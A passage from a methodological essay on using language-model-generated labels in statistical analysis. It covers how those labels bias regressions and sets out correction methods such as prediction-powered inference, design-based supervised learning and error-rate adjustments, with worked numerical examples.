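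The other 21 variables come from Varieties of Democracy, a project in which experts rate countries' political institutions. On these, GPT-5 averaged 0.71 and the experts 0.57. But the model received only a country and a year, with no document to read, and answered from what it had learned in training, so this part of the test is weak evidence of how well models label text. The 1,141 tasks include no comparison among people, so the claim that models are "generally indistinguishable" from human evaluators rests on 23 variables.

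Ratings that closely match the consensus can still bias a regression. Suppose one expert makes random mistakes in rating democracy, while a model consistently overrates rich countries. Both could correlate equally well with the consensus. In a study of whether wealth promotes democracy, the expert's mistakes would only add noise, but the model's would make wealth appear to promote democracy more than it does.

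Defenders of model labels also value consistency. A model applies the same prompt to every record and doesn't get tired as human coders do, which removes a source of random error. But if the model misreads the codebook, the error affects every record of the same kind, whereas the mistakes of several human coders partly cancel out.

### Prompts, memory and shortcuts

Labels can hardly count as measurements if they depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Asirvatham and colleagues wrote 100 versions of their standard prompt, including one of 32 words and a long one in mock-archaic English, and used each to rate 300 excerpts from State of the Union addresses on ten qualities. The average correlation with the standard prompt's ratings ranged from 0.76 for isolationism to 0.98 for a focus on foreign policy. Rewording the definitions of the qualities also made little difference, except for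 anger toward the other party, where the correlation was 0.64.

Correlations this high are reassuring, but they don't measure whether one prompt gives higher ratings overall than another. If a new prompt added ten points to every score, its scores would still have a correlation of 1 with the originals. Small changes in labels can also matter more once the labels are used in a regression. When Ludwig and colleagues varied the model as well as the prompt, some of their estimates changed sign.

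Models do memorize some research data. When Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of 10,000 descriptions of bills in Congress, it completed 344 of them word for word. To test whether models rely on such memories when they label texts, Asirvatham and colleagues compared datasets posted before and after each model's training data ended. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 81.4 percent of the time on the older datasets and 80.6 percent on the newer ones. The confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.2 points to a rise of 2.5, so memorized labels probably explain little of GPT-5's accuracy.

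Another test looked for signs that the model was using knowledge of later events. It used invented earnings-call excerpts for 160 real companies, set at the end of 2013 and randomly made optimistic or pessimistic. The model's ratings of the companies' stock prospects followed the tone of the excerpts and did not correlate with the stocks' performance in 2014.

For a regression, the most relevant test is whether the model takes shortcuts. If it infers a politician's environmental views from his party, its errors will be related to party, and a study of party differences will find differences that aren't in the speeches. Asirvatham and colleagues generated 1,000 campaign speeches for British Labour politicians that never mentioned the environment. The speeches' average pro-environment score was 93.5 out of 100 with pro-environment paragraphs added and 2.2 without them, although the speeches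 were still clearly left-wing without those paragraphs.

They then tried this on real reports about how American counties regulate business. Removing the environmental passages cut the ratings for strict environmental regulation by 81 percent, and at least some of the remainder came from passages the removal had missed. Removing the counties' names did not change the ratings.

These results are good, but they mostly cover the easy case, where a speech doesn't mention the environment and a low rating is the obvious answer. A model could pass this test and still let the speaker's party influence how it interprets an ambiguous sentence about farming.

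### Studies nobody could do by hand

The practical argument for model labels is that they are much cheaper than human ones. Asirvatham and colleagues estimate that rating 100,000 sermons on ten qualities would cost about $700,000 with human readers and $1,083 with GPT-5. The savings let researchers study questions that were previously too expensive.

Their own example is a history of technology. They started with the titles of about 18 million Wikipedia articles and had GPT pick out historically significant technologies in repeated rounds, merge duplicates and discard anything that was never widely adopted, which left about 37,000 technologies. GPT-5 then supplied the years of invention and wide adoption for each, mostly from its own knowledge. Among the roughly 25,000 technologies invented between 1800 and 2010, the typical lag fell from about 50 years to about 5. In a regression, the lag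 shrinks by 0.224 years for each later year of invention, or about 45 years over two centuries.

This is a good case for the argument that large effects survive modest error. Random errors in the invention dates do bias the slope, because a date that is too late also makes the lag too short. If lags had never changed, the estimated slope would be

slope = −(variance of the errors) / (variance of the recorded invention dates)

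For this to equal −0.224, the standard deviation of the errors would have to be nearly half that of the dates, which probably means 20 years or more. The team manually checked a small sample and found the dates accurate, so random error can't plausibly explain the result.

Errors that follow the trend are more dangerous. The prompt gave GPT-5 example dates: 1838 and 1924 for the light bulb, 1942 and 1952 for the fission bomb, and 2005 and 2012 for the iPhone. Those lags shrink from 86 years to 10 to 7, the same pattern the study went on to find, and GPT-5 could have copied it when dating obscure technologies. Even with perfect dates, the dataset would include only technologies that people have already adopted, so one invented in 1990 couldn't appear with a 50-year lag. I think the decline is probably real, but these two problems make its size uncertain.

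### The objection from Proposition 2

The main objection to using labels as they are is a theorem by Ludwig and colleagues (Proposition 2). It applies when a researcher knows only some general guarantee about a model, for example that its labels are never off by more than a certain amount. They show that such a guarantee makes plug-in analysis safe for every question and every collection of documents only if it rules out errors altogether.

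Perfect labels are enough, since every calculation then gives the same answer as the trusted measurement. Any looser limit on the size of the errors can still let them distort a result, because it doesn't control where they occur. Suppose a model rates the severity of adverse events from 0 to 100 and is never off by more than 3 points. In the worst case, every error pushes the estimate as far as possible in the same direction. In a comparison of two drugs, this means ratings 3 points too high for every patient on the new drug and 3 points too low for every patient on the older one, which makes the estimated gap 6 points too large. A limit of 1 point would still allow a distortion of 2 points, and only a limit of zero allows none. The general proof extends this reasoning to any calculation that responds to changes in the labels.

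Because the theorem covers every possible question, it doesn't show that any particular study is wrong. Ludwig and colleagues also ran simulations with bills from Congress whose topics trained people had recorded. They regressed the topic on facts such as the sponsor's party, using model labels without correction. With GPT-4o's labels, half of the combinations of regression and prompt had coverage of at least 92 percent, close to the intended 95. In the worst 5 percent of combinations, coverage was below 64 percent. Many plug-in analyses therefore had nearly accurate confidence intervals, but a researcher with only the model labels couldn't have told which ones.

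Large effects offer limited protection against labeling errors. These errors can shift the observed gap between two groups by as much as the sum of the groups' error rates. If GPT-5 labeled both groups at its median accuracy of 85 percent, each group's error rate would be 15 percent, so only an observed gap larger than 30 percentage points would be certain to have the right sign.

### What a particular study would have to show

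Defenders of plug-in analysis can correctly reply that a study only needs labels whose errors are unrelated to its own variables, not labels that are safe for every question. However, this condition is stricter than it sounds.

When the model extracts the outcome, the estimate is unbiased only if the average error is the same in every group the study compares. Equal sensitivity and specificity across groups don't guarantee this. Even nondifferential errors in a yes/no label shrink the estimate, whether the label is the outcome or the explanatory variable. The case for using yes/no labels as they are therefore usually supports only the more modest claim that the estimate has the right sign on average and is probably too close to zero.

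To make even that claim, a researcher would need a reason to believe the model's error rates don't differ between the groups. The study's design sometimes provides one. In a blinded trial, for example, doctors don't know which drug a patient is taking, so they have little reason to write different notes. The researcher could also hide the drug's name from the model and see whether the labels change, much as Asirvatham and colleagues did with the county names. But this wouldn't reveal a difference in error rates caused by one group's notes being longer or harder to read.

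To claim that the size of the estimate is right as well, she would have to compare model labels with trusted ones in each group and show that the average errors are nearly equal. If she checks m notes per drug, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference in average error is

margin = 1.96 × √[(v₁ + v₀)/m]

where v₁ and v₀ are the variances of the error for the new and the older drug. In the two-drug example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 for both drugs, they are about 0.094 and 0.080. Checking 250 notes per drug gives a margin of about 5 points, half the size of the 10-point difference she is studying. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,700 notes per drug.

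Asirvatham and colleagues originally advised that manually validating a small sample is helpful but "not necessary in many cases". In their May 2026 slides, they write that "validation remains necessary". Checking a handful of notes can reveal a badly worded prompt, but showing that the errors are harmless requires checking hundreds or thousands, and a researcher who has checked that many could use the results to correct the estimate.

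## The case for correcting with a random sample labeled by people

A researcher can use a model to label all her records and then have people check a random sample of a few hundred. From the sample, she can estimate the model's average error and subtract it from her result. This correction works however the model's labels are biased, as long as the sample is random and people label it correctly, which they don't always do.

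Survey statisticians had the idea long before language models existed. In 1938 Jerzy Neyman described *double sampling*, which takes a cheap measurement on a large sample and an expensive one on a small part of it. In 1970 Aaron Tenenbein adapted this to yes/no data, with an error-prone classification for everyone and a correct one for a subsample. Wang, McCormick and Leek brought a related idea to machine learning in 2020. They used the checked records to model how true values relate to a model's predictions, then used that relationship to correct later analyses. This works only if the relationship has the form they assume. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Their method, known as PPI, now has many variants, and they point out that the simplest version is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

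### Correcting an average

Suppose the researcher wants the share of patients who had an adverse event. She has N notes with only a model label, and a further n notes, drawn at random from the same collection, that people have also labeled. Write f for the model label and Y for the truth, each 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The PPI estimate is

estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − fⱼ)

The first sum, over the N unchecked notes, gives the plug-in estimate, and the second, over the n checked notes, gives the average of truth minus label.

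Over many possible samples, the first term averages E[f], the share of all notes that the model would label "yes". The second averages E[Y] − E[f]. Adding them cancels E[f] and leaves E[Y], the true share. This cancellation doesn't depend on how the model labels notes, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. If a model answered "yes" to every note when 20 percent of the notes record an event, the first term would be 100 percent, the second would average −80 percentage points, and their sum would average 20 percent.

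The model's quality does affect precision. The two terms come from separate notes, so their variances add:

SE = √[Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N]

N is usually much larger than n, so the first part dominates. An accurate model makes few errors, so Y − f varies little and the standard error is small.

In the earlier example, the true event rate was 20 percent for the older drug and 30 percent for the new one. The model's sensitivity was 0.80 for the older drug but only 0.50 for the new one, so its labels made the new drug look 1.5 points safer. Now the researcher draws another 250 notes per drug, runs the model on them and has people label them too. For the older drug she should find about 10 misses and 10 false positives, which cancel. For the new drug she should find about 37.5 misses and 8.75 false positives, so truth minus label averages (37.5 − 8.75)/250, or 11.5 points. Adding that average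 raises the new drug's rate from 18.5 to 30 percent. The older drug's rate stays at 20 percent, so the gap is again 10 points.

These are averages, and any one sample of 250 will be somewhat off. The variance of the error is 0.080 for the older drug and 0.172 for the new one, and the variances of the labels are 0.160 and 0.151. The standard error of the corrected gap is therefore

√[(0.080 + 0.172)/250 + (0.160 + 0.151)/5,000]

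which comes to 3.3 points. If she ignored the model and compared only the 250 checked notes per drug, it would be √[(0.160 + 0.210)/250], or 3.8 points. The improvement is small because the model labels the new drug's notes so poorly. With a sensitivity of 0.80 for both drugs, the standard error of the corrected gap would be 2.8.

### How much weight to give the model

PPI can also be less precise than ignoring the model. If the model's labels for the older drug's notes were coin tosses, they would add only noise. The estimated event rate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 4.1 points, compared with 2.5 for the checked notes alone.

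A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by adding a weight, λ. (Here λ is a single number, not the set of error coefficients that had this symbol earlier.) Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show that for an average it amounts to

estimate = (average truth in the checked notes) + λ × (average label in the unchecked notes − average label in the checked notes)

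The bracket compares two random samples from the same collection, so it averages zero across repeated samples, and the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. But if, in a particular sample, the model flags 20 percent of the unchecked notes and only 16 percent of the checked ones, the checked sample probably contains too few events by chance, and the formula adjusts the estimate upward. Setting λ = 0 ignores the model, and setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI.

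The variance is a quadratic function of λ, with its minimum at

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [Var(f) × (1 + n/N)]

For yes/no labels, Cov(Y, f)/Var(f) is the probability of an event in a flagged note minus the probability in an unflagged one. This difference is also the factor by which errors shrink the estimated effect of an extracted explanatory variable. The difference is 0.75 for the older drug and 0.63 for the new one. Dividing by 1.05 gives weights of 0.71 and 0.60, which reduce the standard error of the gap to 3.0 points.

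| Method | Average estimate of the gap (points) | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | −1.5 | 0.8 | −3.0 to 0.0 |
| 250 checked notes per drug alone | 10 | 3.8 | 2.5 to 17.5 |
| PPI | 10 | 3.3 | 3.6 to 16.4 |
| PPI with the best λ for each drug | 10 | 3.0 | 4.1 to 15.9 |

The plug-in interval is by far the narrowest and the only one that typically misses the true gap. The estimate in the bottom row is as precise as one from checking about 400 notes per drug by hand without a model.

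The researcher has to estimate λ from the checked notes, which adds a little noise. PPI++ can be less precise than the checked notes alone in small samples, but never in large ones. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the model helps only if the correlation between label and truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With 250 checked notes the threshold is about 0.06, which almost any usable model would exceed. The correlations in the example are 0.75 and 0.53.

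### Correcting each label

PPI corrects the final estimate. *Design-based supervised learning* (DSL), which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed for social scientists, corrects every record instead. The researcher decides in advance the probability π with which people will check each record. R is 1 if they do check it and 0 if they don't. The corrected label is

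Ỹ = Ŷ + (R/π)(Y − Ŷ)

where Ŷ is the predicted label. An unchecked record simply keeps Ŷ. For a checked record, the formula adds the error it reveals, multiplied by 1/π so that the record also stands in for the similar records that nobody checked.

Suppose people check 1 note in 20, so π = 0.05. If the model misses an event (Ŷ = 0, Y = 1), the corrected label is 20 if someone checks the note and 0 otherwise. Across 20 such notes, one of which is checked, the corrected labels average 1, the true value. For a false positive (Ŷ = 1, Y = 0), the corrected label is −19 if someone checks the note and 1 otherwise, so the average is 0, which is also the true value. In general, R equals 1 with probability π, so R/π averages 1 and Ỹ averages Ŷ + (Y − Ŷ) = Y.

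Individual corrected labels such as 20 and −19 are useless as descriptions of a patient. They are only meant for averages and regressions.

Egami and colleagues use predictions from a second, simpler model as Ŷ instead of the raw model label. They train this model on the checked records to predict the true value from the language model's label and the other variables. They use *cross-fitting* so that the model never predicts records it was trained on. They split the records into groups, five in their tests, and predict each group with a model trained only on checked records from the other groups. If the second model predicts poorly, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased in large samples.

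Choosing π record by record can make the checking much more efficient. Suppose 2 percent of 5,000 notes record an event and the model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 325 notes, 245 of them wrongly, and misses 20 events among the other 4,675. If people check 250 notes at random, they will see about 5 events, and the standard error of the estimated share is about 0.8 points. If they instead check a random 80 of the flagged notes and a random 170 of the rest, they will see about 20 events, and the standard error falls to just under 0.6 points. The formula corrects for the uneven sampling because it divides by the correct π in each group.

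### From averages to regressions

An ordinary linear regression with an extracted outcome needs only one more subtraction. Its bias is the coefficient from regressing the errors on the covariates, so Ludwig and colleagues estimate that coefficient in the checked records and remove it:

corrected coefficient = coefficient from the labels − coefficient from the errors

The error here is label minus truth. In the two-drug example, the labels give a coefficient of −1.5 and the errors give −11.5, so the corrected coefficient is −1.5 − (−11.5) = 10. The formula in the main text of their paper has a plus sign, which would give −13, but the accompanying explanation and the appendix use subtraction. The researcher can get a confidence interval by *bootstrapping*, which means repeating the calculation on many random resamples of both sets of records.

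Logistic regression works similarly. With true outcomes, it finds the coefficients for which

Σ xᵢ(Yᵢ − Pᵢ) = 0

where xᵢ holds the covariates of record i and Pᵢ is the probability of an event that the regression predicts for it. Under DSL, the researcher replaces Yᵢ with the corrected label Ỹᵢ. Under PPI, she uses the model labels and adds the average of x(Y − f) from the checked records:

(1/N) Σ xᵢ(fᵢ − Pᵢ) + (1/n) Σ xⱼ(Yⱼ − fⱼ) = 0

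This correction raises the new drug's predicted probability from 18.5 to 30 percent and leaves the other drug's at 20 percent. The new drug's coefficient goes from −0.10 to 0.54, so its odds ratio rises from 0.91 to 1.71. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the same approach gives valid confidence intervals for a broad class of estimates, including medians and other quantiles.

Correcting an extracted explanatory variable takes more work because its errors affect two parts of the calculation. The slope in a simple regression is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the explanatory one. In the earlier hospital-stay example, where an event adds five days and 10 percent of patients have one, the true covariance is 0.45 and the true variance is 0.09. Labeling errors lower the covariance to about 0.34 and raise the variance to about 0.11, so the researcher estimated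 3.1 days instead of 5. Ludwig and colleagues measure both errors in the checked records, correct each quantity separately and then divide. This also corrects for the selective errors that Farahat described, since the checked records show how long the patients with missed events stayed.

Song and colleagues describe a more general recipe that comes from the double-sampling literature. The researcher runs her analysis three times:

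estimate = (labels, all records) + (truth, checked records) − (labels, checked records)

In large samples this works for most standard analyses, whether the model extracted the outcome, the explanatory variables or both.

### Tests on real documents

Researchers have tested these corrections on collections that people had already labeled in full. They hid most of the human labels, applied the correction, and compared the result with the one calculated from all the human labels.

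Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 tasks. In the first, they drew 10,000 bills from the US Congress, had GPT-3 label whether each one concerned the economy, and used logistic regression to relate this outcome to the sponsor's chamber, party and ideology. The uncorrected estimates were biased, and their 95 percent confidence intervals missed the true values too often. DSL and the hand labels alone both produced intervals with close to 95 percent coverage. With equal numbers of economic and other bills, DSL's typical error was 14 percent smaller than that of the hand labels alone. It was 31 percent smaller when GPT-3's prompt included five examples, which made its labels more accurate.

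For the other 17 tasks, they estimated how common each category was in collections of texts, using labels from Flan-UL2, an open model from 2023, and 100 hand labels. Four of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Model's accuracy | Coverage, model labels alone | Coverage, DSL | Typical error, hand labels alone (points) | Typical error, DSL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 1% | 96% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
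| Emotion | 70% | 67% | 94% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 0% | 95% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 17% | 94% | 3.7 | 3.6 |

DSL restored the coverage even when the model was wrong about most texts, but it improved noticeably on the hand labels only when the model was fairly accurate. On the emotion task, the uncorrected labels had a smaller typical error than DSL (2.9 points versus 3.2) because their bias was small and they avoided the noise from a sample of only 100. However, without the correction, the confidence interval missed the true value a third of the time.

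Ludwig and colleagues also tested the correction in their Monte Carlo simulations with congressional bills. They drew a random sample of 5,000 bills, revealed the human label for 250 of them, and calculated the regression coefficient with and without the correction. They repeated this 1,000 times for every combination of bill topic, sponsor characteristic, model and prompt.

| Model | Median coverage, uncorrected | Coverage at the 5th percentile, uncorrected | Median coverage, corrected | Coverage at the 5th percentile, corrected |
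|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5 nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

The correction helps most in the worst combinations. Corrected intervals still contain the true value slightly less than 95 percent of the time. In every combination, the average squared error was lower with the correction than with the 250 hand labels alone. Bias and coverage were similar with 125 checked bills.

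The correction also makes the choice of prompt matter less. Without it, a researcher could try many prompts and report the answer she likes. After correction, results from every prompt estimate the same quantity, and a better prompt only makes the estimate more precise.

Duan and Pelger's *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates* tested whether good news about a company predicts its stock return in the following month. They used twelve combinations of model and prompt to rate headlines covering 107,495 company-months, then labeled the headlines for about 5 percent of those company-months by hand. The twelve uncorrected coefficients ranged from 0.08 to 0.23. The hand labels alone gave 0.56, with an interval from −0.03 to 1.15. The corrected estimate was 0.31, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.61. These results don't prove that the correction worked, because the true coefficient is unknown, and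 the corrected interval only just excludes zero. But that interval is about half as wide as the one from the hand labels alone, and it doesn't depend on trusting any of the twelve combinations.

The weights mattered in their simulations. When they corrected three inaccurate models with equal weights that added up to one, the intervals were roughly three to four times as wide as those from hand labels alone. With estimated weights and more checking where the models disagreed, the intervals were narrower than those from hand labels in all three simulated settings, though coverage fell to 88 percent in one.

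### Unchecked records as missing data

Jacob Carlson and Melissa Dell have developed a general version of these corrections for economists. Dell and Rambachan (2026) set it out in a lecture, *Measurement with Validation Samples*. In this version, the true label is a variable missing from every record nobody checked. Statisticians have studied missing data for decades, and DSL's correction follows from that work. When every record has the same chance of being checked and Ŷ is the model's own label, averaging the corrected labels gives the PPI estimate.

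The central condition is that the true labels are *missing at random*. Among records that look alike on the variables used to choose the sample, the checked and unchecked ones must not differ systematically in their text or their true labels. The researcher may check more notes from one drug or more flagged notes, since she knows the drug and the flag before she draws the sample, but the chance of checking must not depend on anything else related to the true labels. Every record must also have some chance of being checked. She needs no assumptions about the model's errors if she set these probabilities herself, but she does need further assumptions if she has to estimate them afterward.

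The framework also covers studies that average labels within groups before using them in a regression. In the earlier comparison of hospitals' adverse event shares and average stays, the researcher would first correct each hospital's share. The corrected shares still contain sampling noise, but the noise averages zero and she can calculate its variance, so she can use a standard formula to remove its effect on the slope. Dell and Rambachan apply this method to a well-known index of economic policy uncertainty built by counting newspaper articles that contained certain keywords.

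### What breaks the correction

The most obvious way to violate the missing-at-random condition is to check whichever records are convenient. Suppose the researcher has people read the 250 shortest notes for each drug because short notes take less time to read. If the model catches 80 percent of the new drug's events in short notes but only 50 percent overall, its average error will be −2.5 points in the checked notes, compared with −11.5 across all notes. She will correct the new drug's rate to 21 percent and report a gap of 1 point, with an interval from about −4 to 6. This result will still be wrong, though it will look more trustworthy than the uncorrected one.

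Another common shortcut is to check only the records the model flagged. This removes the false positives but doesn't find the cases the model missed. Even if people checked every flagged note, the rates would be 16 percent for the older drug and 15 percent for the new one, so the new drug would still look safer even though it is more dangerous. Dell and Rambachan make the same objection to checking only texts that contain certain keywords, since the model's errors probably depend on the words in the text. The formula can't correct for the excluded records because they have π = 0, and the formula would have to divide by zero.

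The chance that a record is checked may also depend on its true value. Song and colleagues simulated this with data on house prices, making expensive houses up to ten times as likely to be in the checked sample. Every PPI method they tried gave biased results, and so did the analysis that used only the checked houses. A medical example would be a study that checks notes only for patients who agreed to an interview, if patients with serious events agreed less often.

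Less obviously, checked records from a different population can give the wrong correction even when the model's error rates are the same in both populations. Suppose the researcher borrows 250 checked notes from another hospital, where the model has the same sensitivity (0.50) and specificity (0.95) as on the new drug's notes, but only 10 percent of patients had an event. The misses and false positives there almost cancel, so the average error is only −0.5 percentage points. Subtracting it would raise her estimate for the new drug from 18.5 to 19 percent, when the truth is 30. Because she knows the error rates are the same, she could instead use the Rogan–Gladen formula, which gives (0.185 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 30 percent.

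But she would have to assume that the error rates carry over. She might equally assume that "yes" labels are correct equally often in both hospitals, and that "no" labels are too, but this would lead to a different correction. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, prove that both assumptions can hold only if the event is equally common in the two places or the labels are perfect. They also give reasons to doubt that a model's performance carries over at all. In one study of satellite-based predictions of 115 social and environmental variables, the typical share of variation explained fell from 44 to 22 percent when the test areas were farther from the training areas. Similarly, if a provider updates the model halfway through a project, notes checked under the old version don't measure the errors of the new one.

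Random sampling doesn't help if the researcher decides how much to check after seeing her results. Suppose the drugs don't differ. She has people check notes in five equal batches, recalculates the gap after each batch, and stops as soon as it is significant. She will find a significant difference about 14 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. Rechecking only the labels that produced a surprising result is worse, because the probability of checking a label then depends on the answer she wanted. She can use the model labels to decide which notes to check, as in the example with rare events, but she has to set each note's probability of being checked before anyone reads the notes.

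The last mistake, which feels like good practice, is to rewrite a prompt until it does well on the checked notes and then use the same notes to measure the remaining error. The prompt will suit those notes better than the rest, so the measured error is too small and the correction falls short. Ludwig and colleagues recommend using the validation sample both to choose a prompt and to correct the estimate, but Duan and Pelger warn that tuning on the checked records breaks the correction unless the researcher takes precautions.

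Song and colleagues measured a severe case, in which they trained a prediction model on data that included 1,000 checked records and then used the same records for the correction. For three of the four coefficients, the 90 percent intervals contained the truth only about half the time. When the team kept the training data separate, coverage returned to around 90 percent. Choosing among a few prompts should do less damage, since a trained model can fit individual records much more closely than a short prompt can.

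The simplest precaution is to develop the prompt on one set of notes and draw a fresh random sample for the correction. A researcher who can't check enough notes for two sets can use cross-fitting, as in DSL. She divides her notes into groups. For each group, she tunes a prompt on the checked notes from the other groups, then uses it to label and correct the notes in that group. The prompts may differ slightly between groups, but she never uses a prompt on the notes she tuned it on.

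## The case for modeling the errors when the truth cannot be checked

To correct an estimate with a validation sample, a researcher needs records that contain both the true label and the other variables in her analysis. Sometimes no such records exist. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) describes a study that inferred charitable donors' ethnicity from their names. North Carolina voter files show how often such guesses are right, because voters there report their own ethnicity, but the files don't record donations.

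For other variables, it is unclear what the true label would be. *Regression with Many Generated Controls* (2026) gives the example of a patient's "severity", which researchers could check only by asking doctors to read the records and give an opinion. If the doctors disagree, nobody can say whose opinion is correct. Sentiment and policy uncertainty raise the same problem. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) argue that researchers should tie such concepts to explicit criteria. If "severe" meant admission to intensive care, people could check it. But better definitions wouldn't help when the true value is missing from the data, as donations are from a voter file.

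A researcher who can't check her labels has to assume something about how the errors arise. Most of the methods below assume there are no differential or selective errors, which are the ones most likely to reverse a finding.

### Correcting from an error rate measured elsewhere

In the earlier hospital-stay example, an adverse event added five days, but labeling errors shrank the estimate to 3.1. Suppose a test of the same model at another hospital found that 4.5 percent of all notes were false positives and 2 percent were misses. The model flagged 12.5 percent of the researcher's own patients. If the other hospital's error rates apply to her patients, Aigner's formula implies that her estimate retains 1 − 0.045/0.125 − 0.02/0.875, or about 0.62, of the true difference. Dividing 3.1 by 0.62 gives five days. She can make this correction without comparing true labels with lengths of stay.

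Battaglia and colleagues use similar information but add back the lost share instead of dividing. In a regression with no other variables, the correction is

corrected estimate = estimate × [1 + FP/p + FN/(1 − p)]

where FP and FN are the shares of all records that are false positives and misses, and p is the share the model flags. Their original version treats the two errors as equally common, so it needs only FP. That suits a classifier trained on similar data better than a general-purpose language model, which in Farahat's job postings made about 300 false positives and 2,600 misses.

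This formula is an approximation for rare errors, so in the hospital example it gives 4.3 days instead of 5. It is nearly exact in a simulation by Battaglia and colleagues, in which 1.2 percent of 25,000 records had wrong labels. It raised the coverage of the intervals in that simulation from about 5 percent to close to 95 percent.

Battaglia and colleagues also applied their correction to 1.27 million US job postings from January 2022. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on thousands of human labels, had labeled each job by whether it offered remote work. It agreed with people on 98 percent of 4,050 test postings. Within each occupation, they regressed the logarithm of pay on this label. The average size of the coefficient was 0.226 before correction and 0.337 after, which correspond to pay gaps of about 25 and 40 percent. Only 17.3 percent of the uncorrected estimates fell inside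 the corrected 95 percent intervals.

These corrections depend heavily on the false-positive rate in each occupation, which a single test of 4,050 postings can't measure. If 1 percent of postings are false positives and another 1 percent are misses, the estimate shrinks by 4 percent where the model flags half the postings, but by about half where it flags 2 percent.

The correction can also make the distortion from selective errors worse. When events had no effect but the model wrongly flagged patients with longer stays, the plug-in estimate was 3.9 days, and dividing by 0.62 raises it to 6.3. In other cases the correction helps too little. When the model missed the events of patients with longer stays, the plug-in estimate was 1.6 days, and the same division raises it only to 2.6, still far from the true 5.

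### Estimating the variable and the regression together

Some extracted variables are averages of many small observations. The newspaper index of economic policy uncertainty is one. In the simplest model of Battaglia and colleagues, each month has an unobserved rate of uncertainty θ, and each of its C articles contains the index's keywords with probability θ. The observed share differs from θ by chance, so a regression of next month's employment on it finds only

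Var(θ) / [Var(θ) + average of θ(1 − θ)/C]

of the true slope. If θ averages 10 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, about half the slope remains with 100 articles a month and 91 percent with 1,000.

To recover the rest, they estimate θ and the regression in one step. They specify how likely the observed text is for each value of θ, how likely the outcome is, and how θ varies across records. They multiply these probabilities to get a single likelihood for all the data. A simulation algorithm then estimates the slope while averaging over the plausible values of θ, instead of treating one estimate of θ as exact.

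They tested this on the work diaries of 916 chief executives, from which earlier researchers had derived an index of management style. With the full diaries, which averaged 88 activities, the plug-in and joint estimates of the index's relationship with company sales were almost identical, at 0.400 and 0.402. When they kept only a tenth of the activities, the plug-in estimate fell to 0.211 and its interval included zero, while the joint estimate was 0.439. The joint method did less well on the relationship between the index and having an MBA, where its estimate fell from 0.606 to 0.323.

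Joint estimation removes only the errors that the researcher has described correctly. If newspapers used the keywords more often in election years, whether or not policy was more uncertain, a model that includes only random errors would count the increase as a rise in policy uncertainty.

### Simulating the labeling errors

Christensen and colleagues correct regressions on a yes/no label by imitating its errors and measuring the damage. Their *coupled-label bootstrap* needs only the shares of false positives and misses and the number of records used to measure them. It works as follows:

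1. Run the plug-in regression. Keep its slope and its residuals, the part of each outcome that the regression leaves unexplained.
2. For each record, draw an artificial true label and an artificial model label. Both usually match the record's actual label, but the pair forms a false positive or a miss with the measured probabilities.
3. Build an artificial outcome from the artificial true label, using the plug-in slope and the record's residual multiplied by a random number.
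4. Regress the artificial outcomes on the artificial model labels, and record how far the new slope is from the plug-in slope.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. Use the typical shift to correct the plug-in slope and the spread of the shifts to build the interval.

An ordinary bootstrap resamples the records without changing their labels, so it adds no new labeling errors and can't measure the effect of such errors. A simpler alternative treats the model's labels as true and corrupts them, but this also fails in general, because new false positives can then appear only among records the model didn't flag, which may differ from the rest. In simulations where half the records had the property, the intervals from this simpler method contained the true value 53 to 73 percent of the time.

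The coupled version reached 93 to 95 percent coverage after two adjustments, one for uncertainty in the error rates and one for rare labels. Coverage was lower when only 5 percent of records had the property. It was 79 percent with 8,000 records, of which 1.7 percent were false positives and another 1.7 percent were misses.

They applied the method to 16,315 job postings for hotels and restaurants in San Diego, of which DistilBERT had flagged 2.4 percent as remote.

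| Method | Effect of remote work on log pay | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.649 | 0.600 to 0.697 |
| Correction of Battaglia and colleagues | 0.897 | 0.668 to 1.126 |
| Coupled-label bootstrap, adjusted | 0.899 | 0.752 to 1.062 |

The corrected intervals are much wider, mainly because the false-positive rate of 0.9 percent is estimated from about nine wrong labels in 1,000 checked postings. The corrections are probably also too small, because they use an approximation that works when errors are rare, and at that rate more than a third of the flagged postings are false positives. Under the same assumptions, Aigner's exact formula gives about 1.05.

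Christensen and colleagues had no measured miss rate, so they set it equal to the false-positive rate and then doubled it as a check. The bootstrap estimate rose only to 0.905, because even twice as many misses would be a tiny share of the unflagged postings. But this check changes only the number of remote jobs the model misses, not which ones. Farahat calculates that when a property is rare, misses become the main source of bias once outcomes in the missed records differ from those in the caught records by about half the true effect.

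### Outcome gaps from name-based probabilities

Tax records don't include race, so researchers comparing racial groups often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group.

Suppose a neighborhood has two equally common surnames. A person with the first has a 90 percent chance of being Black and a 10 percent chance of being White. For the second, the chances are 20 and 80 percent. Of the people with the first surname, 75 percent are registered Democrats, compared with 40 percent of those with the second. A common method counts each person toward both groups in proportion to these probabilities. It gives Democratic shares of 69 percent for Black residents and 44 percent for White residents, a gap of 25 points.

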